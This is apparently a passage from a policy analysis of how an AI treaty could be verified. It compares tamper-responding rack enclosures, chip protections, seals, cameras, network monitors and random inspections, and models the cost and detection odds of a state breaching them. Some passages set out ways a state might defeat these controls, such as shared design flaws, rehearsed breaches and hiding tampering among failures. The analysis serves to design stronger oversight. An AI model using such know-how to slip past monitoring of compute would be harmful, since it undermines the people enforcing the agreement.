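An enclosure also makes it harder to take the hardware to a laboratory. Someone could replace a single sealed accelerator with a dummy and take the original to specialists elsewhere. A rack would be much harder to move unnoticed, because it is large and moving it would interrupt its power, coolant and network connections. However, the state owns the building and could bring the specialists and their tools to the rack.

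Those tools could be simpler than the ones needed for a chip. ENISA distinguishes attacks on a whole enclosure from attacks on circuit boards and on the inside of a chip, which require very precise and specialised tools. A rack's wall protects against covert removal but is a larger and coarser target than a chip.

Petrie and Aarne warn that the larger surface also leaves more room for flaws. Suppose a single-accelerator enclosure has a 1 percent chance of containing a manufacturing flaw that an attacker can use. If flaws are equally common per square metre, a rack enclosure with 17 times the surface has about a 16 percent chance. In a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, flaws would expose about 1,000 accelerators if each had its own enclosure, and about 16,000 if each rack had one. Better inspection at the factory could reduce both numbers, but a rack enclosure would need far fewer flaws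 per square metre to be equally safe.

Rack and single-accelerator enclosures are harder to compare on the openings in their walls. A rack enclosure needs openings for wide pipes and heavy power connections, and each is a possible weak point. Single-accelerator enclosures have smaller openings, but the data centre needs 72 times as many enclosures, and each must let heat, power and data through. An attacker needs only one usable opening per enclosure, so a rack enclosure has to protect all of its openings well.

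Twenty practice attacks that each destroyed a full rack would cost $80 million, compared with about $1.1 million if each destroyed a single accelerator. But an attacker doesn't always need working equipment. ENISA has a separate category for non-functional samples, which are good enough for studying a device's mechanical design. A state could practise on enclosures filled with scrap, so a treaty should control the supply of spare enclosures and sensors as well as accelerators.

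A rack seems unlikely to be 72 times as expensive to breach once a state has a reliable method. In the earlier example, each breach would have to cost $720,000, enough to pay a team of 20 for nine weeks at $100 an hour each. It is more plausible that a breach could be 72 times as likely to be detected, because even a single effective sensor could raise the detection rate that much.

A rack enclosure doesn't have to meet either condition if the accelerators inside keep their own protection. The attacker then has to breach both the rack and each accelerator, at a cost of *c*(rack)/72 + *c*(chip) per accelerator. If each rack breach has a 0.72 percent chance of detection and each accelerator breach 0.01 percent, the overall chance of detection for 7,200 accelerators rises from 51 to 76 percent. The enclosure would also keep tools away from the chips, which would increase the cost of breaching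 them. A rack enclosure is therefore much more useful as an additional barrier than as a replacement for protection in the chip.

The encrypted connections in a Vera Rubin rack already provide part of an inner barrier. But encryption doesn't stop the rack's owner from running a forbidden job, so a treaty would also need protected hardware that enforces the rules or records whether they are followed.

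### When one method works on every enclosure

The detection formula assumes that each breach carries an independent risk of detection. But a state might find a weakness shared by every enclosure of the same design. If that weakness lets it avoid every sensor and leave no trace, it can breach 100 enclosures with no more risk of detection than breaching one.

Suppose a state has a 30 percent chance of finding such a method, and otherwise faces a 5 percent chance of detection at each of 100 racks. The possibility of finding the method lowers the overall chance of detection from 99.4 percent to about 70 percent. Breaching more racks can't raise it above 70 percent, because a state that has the method isn't detected at any of them.

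Even 70 percent is too optimistic if the state can test its method on its own enclosures first and attack only if it works. Most of the attacks that the parties would have detected would then never happen. Some of those abandoned attacks count as successes for the treaty, because the enclosures deterred the state. But the parties would have little chance of detecting an attack that did go ahead.

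Practice can't make a state certain of avoiding detection, though. To be 95 percent confident that 100 rack breaches carried less than a 10 percent overall risk of detection, a state would need about 2,800 practice breaches in a row without an alarm or a visible trace. For 7,200 single-accelerator enclosures, it would need about 205,000. A state is unlikely to do this, so it would have to rely on understanding how the sensors work and what inspectors look for.

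Keeping the design secret, which Petrie and Aarne consider common in secure hardware, would make that understanding harder to gain. Rival states can't rely fully on secrecy because each needs to examine the design for back doors. They could still keep some inspection techniques secret, since an inspector doesn't have to explain every test to the owner.

Small differences between enclosures help more than a few different designs. If every wall has its own random pattern, as in IBM's cryptographic cards, the attacker has to repeat some of the work for each one. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators that relied on different designs instead would need 14 equally common ones to keep each design below 7,200 accelerators. With fewer designs, the state could develop one method for the weakest and ignore the others.

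Chips can share weaknesses as well. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey in which Ilhan and colleagues conclude that no single way of checking how a chip was designed and made gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Possible flaws include malicious components from outside suppliers and a different piece of silicon swapped in during packaging, and nobody can patch these flaws after installation.

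A state that planted such a flaw would pay once to develop it and almost nothing more for each accelerator it attacked. It might not have to open an enclosure, in which case the enclosure's size and sensors would not matter.

Flaws in a rack's wall are easier to correct than flaws in a chip. The parties could replace a panel or add a sensor without waiting for new accelerators. They would still have to visit every affected rack and might have to open it, but the weakness could last only months instead of the life of the chip. The model leaves out this advantage.

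Shared weaknesses can also work against the attacker. If inspectors discover one altered enclosure and learn what to look for, they can re-examine all the others. They might then find 100 breaches made by a method that had seemed undetectable, provided that each left some physical trace.

The chance that somebody talks also doesn't follow the formula, because it depends on how many people know about the operation, not directly on the number of breaches. If each breach took one person a week, 7,200 single-accelerator breaches would occupy 144 people for a year. If each person had a 0.5 percent chance of exposing the operation, the overall chance of exposure would be 51 percent. A team of five that spent a week on each of 100 racks would do as much work as ten people do in a year. If the state used only ten people, the chance would be about 5 percent.

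In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence among six largely independent ways to check compliance. They warn that the value of the first two depends on how well accomplices keep the secret. Still, a whistleblower and a tamper sensor can more reasonably be treated as independent than two sensors of the same design, because a flaw in the enclosure doesn't make staff less likely to report a violation.

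### How well secure hardware has held up

There is little public evidence about attacks on secure enclosures. Petrie and Aarne mention rumours that the US government has private projects with more advanced protections than commercial devices have. States may also have undisclosed attacks, so the absence of a publicly known break is weak evidence that a device is secure.

Attackers can sometimes bypass a strong enclosure through software. Researchers extracted a key from the IBM 4758, an older cryptographic card, by exploiting a weakness in its software, and left the enclosure intact. The same could happen to a sealed rack, which runs much more software and exchanges far more data with the outside world.

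Physical attacks have also become cheaper than defenders expected. Researchers attacked the memory of a modern server with less than $1,000 of second-hand equipment, after companies that sell confidential computing had argued that hardware attacks require expensive equipment and carefully controlled laboratories. That server had no tamper-responding enclosure, so we can infer little from the attack about the cost of getting through one. But it shows that cost estimates made before anyone has tried an attack can be badly wrong.

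According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, the electron microscopes and focused ion beams used to examine and edit chips are also becoming cheaper. Chipmakers need this equipment to find faults in their own products, so governments can't easily keep it off the market. ENISA classes focused ion beams as specialised equipment that an attacker could obtain without undue effort, although few people can use them well. An attack that is too expensive when the parties install an enclosure may therefore become affordable during the life of the accelerators.

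Seals have a longer history because nuclear inspectors rely on them. Petrie and Aarne cite work by Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco showing that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated. They still think it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without detection, and suggest combining several kinds of seal and tamper resistance. That difficulty is plausible if each seal needs separate, delicate work. Sealing whole racks is less reassuring, because the state would have to defeat the seals on only 100 racks to free 7,200 accelerators.

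Petrie and Aarne judge that the best current enclosures are very difficult to defeat but that states can probably do it. They find it hard to estimate the additional cost per device (*c* in the model), which is the most important number for a treaty. If breaching each rack cost $5 million, a state would do better to buy new accelerators. If it cost $50,000, or less than $700 per accelerator, the treaty would depend almost entirely on detection.

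Existing security ratings don't supply the number either. ENISA gives points for the time, skill, inside knowledge, sample devices, equipment and access needed to develop an attack and to repeat it on another device, then adds the two scores. An attack would score 38 points if developing it took several kinds of expert more than a month, with inside knowledge, a working device, several custom-built tools and unlimited access, and one expert with unlimited access and more easily obtained equipment could then repeat it within a week. The highest rating requires 35 points, so a device could qualify if no easier attack existed, even though each further breach would take no more than a week.

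The scale also doesn't fully account for a state's advantages in time and access. Work beyond one month adds no points, although a state could spend years. Unlimited access adds no points either, because the attacker doesn't risk discovery, and a state has nearly unlimited access to equipment in its own building. The parties can use a top rating to rule out weak designs, but not to estimate how many racks a state could open in a year.

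Baker and colleagues are similarly cautious. Based on existing research and 18 interviews with experts, they think states will probably be able to get round monitoring by chips and attached devices until engineers make substantial progress. They say the remaining work includes designing and manufacturing tamper-proof server enclosures.

Some assessments of AI data centres are more optimistic because they consider an owner who wants to keep the attacker out, whereas under a treaty the owner may be the attacker. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says that operators can already use proven technology to build data centres that protect AI models from advanced state attackers. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* likewise bases its other protections on the building's physical security.

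The MIRI paper considers an untrusted owner, and its author expects defenders to have the advantage when it comes to hidden signals from a guarded site, where inspectors can arrive without warning and take hardware apart. That advantage may not hold against a state that has months alone with a sealed rack.

### The missing test

No one appears to have publicly red-teamed a sealed AI server or rack by hiring attackers to try to defeat it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that researchers haven't extensively tested even existing tamper protections on high-performance AI chips. Baker and colleagues call for red-teaming by companies and intelligence agencies, and suggest a contest run by NIST, the US standards agency.

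The closest example at server scale is the ENFORCER SRX1. Its vendor claims on HashiCorp's site that unauthorised people can't reach its data or computation, even with physical access. A laboratory tested it against a standard for its level 4 certificate, but no public report gives the cost of a breach or the results of an attack by a team with a state's resources.

Work on AI hardware is at an earlier stage. A talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) covered a self-destruct response for a graphics processor. The talk could help show whether such a response disables the chip, but not whether an attacker could get through a rack's wall without triggering it. TamperSec, which develops enclosures for AI hardware, says in a job advertisement posted by jonathan h that its product prevents nanometre-scale changes to chips. The advertisement includes no test results.

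A useful test would measure all three unknowns in the model: how much the attackers spent before their first success, how much each later breach cost, and how often the sensors or a later inspection revealed a breach. The attackers should try several enclosures of the same design, because testers can't learn from a single success how much cheaper the next breach would be. The testers could fill the racks with broken accelerators to avoid destroying $4 million of equipment each time.

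The test wouldn't need to be large. If the system detected all three of a team's attempts, the testers could be 95 percent confident that it would detect at least 37 percent of similar attempts by that team. This is far above the 2.3 percent that a rack needs in the example. But the result would apply only to attackers as good as the team, and the people best able to imitate a state's attack work for states. If rival governments each let their own laboratories attack the same design, they would learn more about it than from any private test, but each would have a reason to keep its most successful method secret.

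## Are tamper-responding enclosures needed if inspectors can watch the building?

Nobody has shown that an enclosure can keep out a state that spends months alone with it. A treaty could instead ensure the state is never alone with the hardware. If inspectors live at the data centre, check everyone who enters and watch the racks on camera, anyone who wants to open a rack has to get tools past them and work unseen. A seal that visibly shows tampering might then be enough, and a $4 million rack would not need a circuit that can destroy it.

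In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that wider access for inspectors can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. In their low-tech scheme, each country declares its data centres and registers its chips. Inspectors count the chips and check the identities of a random sample. Both sides then monitor the fence and the entrances, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do under the START nuclear arms treaty. Cameras inside point at the chips to show that nobody removes, adds or alters any.

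Cameras can also make up for weak protection in the chips. Scher and Thiergart think that operating licences in the firmware of current chips are very unlikely to withstand attacks by a state, but might be effective if cameras watched the chips.

They also favour a rule that inspectors could check without seeing any code. Operators would connect accelerators in pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a model's text inputs and outputs, but not the updates pods would have to exchange in a large training run. Inspectors would examine the network equipment, and cameras would show if anyone changed it later. The limit might also block permitted work with images or video, and new training methods might need less communication between pods.

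Harack and colleagues also rely on watching the hardware. They describe two ways to check computations, one using the confidential computing in existing chips and the other using devices that record network traffic. For both, they assume that the two sides inspect all the hardware together and then monitor it continuously.

Baker and colleagues give cameras a smaller role, as a supplement to six layers of verification. Three of those layers are technical: security features in the chips, network monitors, and sensors for quantities such as power use. They would put the monitoring devices in tamper-evident enclosures and routinely inspect a random sample. They would use tamper-proof servers that block forbidden work for a separate purpose, to deal with undeclared accelerators.

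### Monitors instead of trusted chips

MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* relies least on enclosures. It expects full protection against tampering by a highly capable state won't arrive soon, if ever. Seals and physically unclonable functions are a useful extra in its design, but guards, cameras and sensors have to monitor the equipment while it is in use.

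Researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and the system overview concludes that they failed at anything beyond extremely simple chips. In the overview's own design, both sides need to trust only simple parts without computing logic. One kind of optical splitter, for example, is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

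Monitors on the network links send the Verifier hashes of the traffic, as in the gateway designs described earlier. To check a piece of work, the two sides use an isolated room in the Prover's data centre with three small computer clusters. The Prover trusts one, the Verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. A check proceeds as follows:

1. The Verifier picks some hashes at random, and the Prover supplies the matching data to all three clusters.
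2. Each cluster confirms that the data matches the hashes, then repeats the computation that the Prover declared.
3. The clusters compare their findings. A result leaves the room only if all three agree, and both sides see exactly what leaves.

Repeating a large model's work takes fast accelerators, which the Verifier may not trust either. A small, simple computer therefore gives the accelerators the inputs but withholds the Prover's claimed answer, so they have to do the calculation rather than copy the result.

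With this arrangement, the Prover gains little by altering an accelerator if the accelerator's traffic still has to match the declared work. Switching off the Verifier's monitors wouldn't help, because the Verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped arriving. The Prover would have to make the monitors produce false hashes that still held up when the Verifier asked for the data.

A forbidden model could remain in the accelerators' memory between permitted jobs. The Verifier could erase it by filling all the memory with random data, then check that the memory was filled by requesting randomly chosen pieces of that data within a time limit. A machine that had kept space for a hidden model couldn't store all the data and would fail to answer in time. The system overview estimates that the process would take tens of minutes for a pod's working memory and hours for its storage drives.

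Several parts of the system don't exist yet. Nobody has built a hardwired device that strips hidden signals from network traffic to the necessary standard, and the best earlier version used a programmable switch. Nobody has shown that a timing test can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's, so the servers might have to be disconnected from each other during a memory check. How to install the monitors securely and how to power them are also open questions.

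Baker and colleagues also point out that a network monitor is useful only if the data is unencrypted or the owner shares the key. Monitors close to the accelerators would require changes to proprietary equipment, while those farther away capture less of the traffic. Newer racks that encrypt their internal links are harder to monitor from inside, although a monitor at the edge of the pod could still work.

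### How soon each approach could be ready

The published estimates favour inspection, at least as a first step.

| Measure | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at declared sites | Less than 1 year, high feasibility | Scher and Thiergart |
| Joint monitoring of fences and entrances | Less than 2 years, high feasibility | Scher and Thiergart |
| Tamper-evident chips, including seals and cameras | 1 to 5 years, high feasibility | Scher and Thiergart |
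| Tamper-proof chips, including destructive enclosures | 1 to 5 years, medium feasibility | Scher and Thiergart |
| The full flexHEG design | 2 to 5 years, medium feasibility | Scher and Thiergart |
| Monitoring devices outside the chip | Perhaps several months of focused work | Harack and colleagues |
| Reliable rules for computations in data centres | Not possible today, but possible after five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
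| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Possible at short notice, but of uncertain reliability | Baker and colleagues |

Scher and Thiergart rate a measure "high" if they know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" if it needs some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. They have low confidence in most of these figures and assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The goal in the system overview is a system that the parties could deploy in weeks or months, for less than 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 percent. No one has yet built a complete system to test whether this is achievable.

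Inspectors cost little compared with the hardware at a large site. If staffing one guard post around the clock takes five people at $200,000 a year each, the post costs $3 million over three years. That is about 0.05 percent of the price of the 1,400 racks in a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, but more than 1 percent of the hardware's price at a site with fewer than 75 racks. Enclosures could be a better investment at these smaller sites because a site with fewer racks spends less on them, though a site with only a few racks may still need occasional visits.

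Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic case, that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, a treaty would have to cover small data centres too.

### How many units to inspect

Inspectors don't have to examine every unit. If a share *p* of the units has been altered and an inspector examines *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one altered unit is

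1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 5 percent of units have been altered and inspectors check 60 at random, the chance of finding at least one altered unit is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent. The number of inspections needed to reach a given chance depends on the share of units altered and hardly at all on the size of the data centre.

However, a violation of a fixed size is harder to find in a larger fleet. If a state alters 7,200 of its 100,000 accelerators, inspectors need to sample about 40 for a 95 percent chance of finding an altered one. If it alters 7,200 out of a million, inspectors need to sample about 415. If better training methods let the state cheat by altering only 100 out of 100,000, they need to sample about 3,000. Harack and colleagues warn that sampling also can't guard against an attack that needs only one altered unit.

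The formula also assumes that an inspector always recognises an altered unit. If the inspector recognises only a fraction *r* of them, the chance becomes 1 − (1 − *rp*)^*n*. If 5 percent of units are altered and the inspector recognises one in ten of them, 60 inspections have only a 26 percent chance of success, and reaching 95 percent would take about 600. If the state can alter a chip without leaving any trace, *r* is zero and no number of inspections will help. A seal that makes alterations easier to recognise can therefore help more than a larger sample.

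The Verifier can sample computations in the same way. The system overview considers zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the Prover show that a computation followed the rules without revealing its data. At the speed of one published system, 100 accelerators could prove about 11,000 requests a day to a model with 13 billion parameters. If every proof succeeded, the Verifier could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.028 percent of that day's requests broke the rules, even in a fleet of 200,000 accelerators. But the sample has to come from a complete record, so sampling can't detect work on machines that nobody monitors.

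### Sites that inspectors can't enter

A seal reveals tampering only if someone checks it, so where inspectors aren't allowed, the hardware has to signal an intrusion itself. Even an enclosure that only erases keys can do this. Harack and colleagues describe "liveness pings", random challenges that a device answers every few seconds using its private key. If the enclosure erased the key, the answers would stop.

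Accelerators can also go silent for innocent reasons. At the 5 percent yearly failure rate assumed earlier, about 14 of 100,000 would fail each day. A state could hide some tampering among these failures unless it had to send the silent units to a joint facility. The Verifier would also need a way to settle disputes. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then escalating to a focused investigation, a temporary pause of the cluster and finally partial penalties.

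Military hardware is harder to inspect. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even after five years of serious work, mainly because states won't accept detailed checks of such sensitive equipment. For larger military systems, the sealed shipping containers described earlier would depend on tamper response, because inspectors might not see a container for months.

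An undeclared site has no inspectors, cameras or network monitors. Scher and Thiergart doubt that a treaty can rely on finding secret data centres, although the chances of finding one improve above about 50,000 chips. They estimate that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers, so a state might be able to power a large site without the public grid.

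Baker and colleagues propose dealing with undeclared clusters either by tracking each chip from the factory onwards or by using servers that stop working if they don't receive permission. The second approach works only if someone fits the protection before the accelerators disappear, so it can't help with the many existing accelerators whose owners are unknown.

Better inspections at declared sites could push cheating towards hidden ones because, as Baker and colleagues note, a state will choose the violation it is least likely to be caught committing. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations at declared sites but the parties would discover only 20 percent of hidden clusters, a state able to do either would choose a hidden cluster. Its risk of being caught would be about 20 percent, however much was spent on guards at declared sites.

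### Long gaps between visits

An inspector who visits twice a year may find a broken seal after the state has finished a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues note that developing a frontier model usually takes several months. Suppose a forbidden run takes three months and visits come at random times. If the average gap between visits is six months, the chance that nobody visits during the run is *e*^(−3/6), or about 61 percent. With an average gap of one month, the chance falls to 5 percent.

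A tamper response can help here because it acts when the intrusion happens. If an alarm stops the accelerators until an inspector arrives, the state immediately loses the use of them, so even a reversible response may be enough. Frequent visits or resident inspectors would achieve much the same result. The choice depends mostly on how many sites there are and how much access their owners will allow.

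### When a state leaves the agreement

Seals, cameras and network monitors give the other parties no control over the hardware once a government expels the inspectors. Scher and Thiergart focus on covert violations and leave withdrawal and enforcement to other work.

An openly hostile state can attack as often as it likes. The system overview argues that a state attacking covertly would have to defeat every layer of defence at the same time, even after rehearsing on replicas. Once it had openly withdrawn, it could defeat the layers one by one.

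A destructive response would destroy some of such a state's hardware. Suppose the state seizes the data centre with 1,400 racks and destroys 100 of them, worth $400 million, while learning how to open the enclosures. If it then succeeds with 90 percent of the rest, it keeps 1,170 racks, or about 84,000 accelerators, and loses only 16 percent of the racks it seized.

A better enclosure might let only 10 percent of the later attempts succeed. The state would then free 130 racks, or about 9,400 accelerators, more than four times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. The response would have to destroy about 98 percent of the racks to leave the state with fewer accelerators than DeepSeek used, or 99.8 percent if the state had ten such data centres.

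The value of partial destruction depends on what the other parties fear. Destroying 90 percent of the state's accelerators would set it back severely, which helps if they fear being overtaken. It protects them much less if they fear a single model that a few thousand accelerators can train.

The tamper response also slows the state down. If a team needs a week to open each rack, 20 teams working without failures would need less than two weeks to free enough accelerators for a training run the size of DeepSeek's, but more than a year to free 1,170 racks. But the state could shorten this by training more teams before it left.

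The owner could also wait for the enclosure's batteries to run out. The enclosure could destroy the accelerators before that happens, but then a long power cut could destroy working racks. If licences expire, an owner who waits loses normal use of the accelerators. Harack and colleagues suggest tying each renewal to a fresh challenge, so that the owner can't stockpile licences. If a licence lasted a week, a departing state would have at most a week of normal use before it had to break the licence check. An enclosure could protect that check, or the chip could contain thousands of separate checks, as in Petrie's off-switches.

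Some states may refuse to let a foreign body issue the licences. Harack et al. and Baker et al. both describe a milder version in which the Prover issues its own licences while the Verifier watches. This is useful against covert cheating, but after an exit the state could keep issuing them.

The other parties can also respond without relying on the hardware. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls, withdrawing from the agreement in return, and cyber or military attacks. A large training run would give them several months to act. If these threats are credible, they may not need accelerators that destroy themselves. They need a technical response most when the state could do serious harm with its existing models, which it could start using on the first day.

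### Which protection helps most in each case

| Case | Protection in the chip | Enclosure around a server or rack | Monitoring of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | Helps most, because it travels with the chip | Helps little unless the factory fits it | Stops removal from declared sites only |
| Covert cheating where inspectors have access | Provides signed records, which need other checks | Adds evidence and covers gaps between visits | Helps most |
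| Covert cheating where they don't | Lets the hardware report from a distance | Helps most if someone fits it in advance, by protecting the keys and reporting intrusions | Not available |
| Open exit | Could help most if new chips had distributed off-switches | Helps most with existing accelerators, if its response is destructive and very reliable | Gives immediate warning but no control |

A smuggler has little reason to attack a rack enclosure that stays behind in the data centre. Enclosures are easiest to do without when the concern is covert cheating at a site open to inspectors. The state controls the building but can't use that control freely while others watch, and a large operation needs many people to keep a secret. Baker and colleagues note that Meta listed 529 contributors to Llama 3, but they expect automation to reduce the number of staff who could report a violation.

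If a government openly left the agreement, distributed off-switches would do more than a rack enclosure. But no accelerator has them yet, so for years an enclosure would be the only one of the three measures that could disable most of a state's accelerators. To have the destructive circuits in place when a government left, the parties would have to install them while everyone was still cooperating and accept the risk of false alarms throughout that time.
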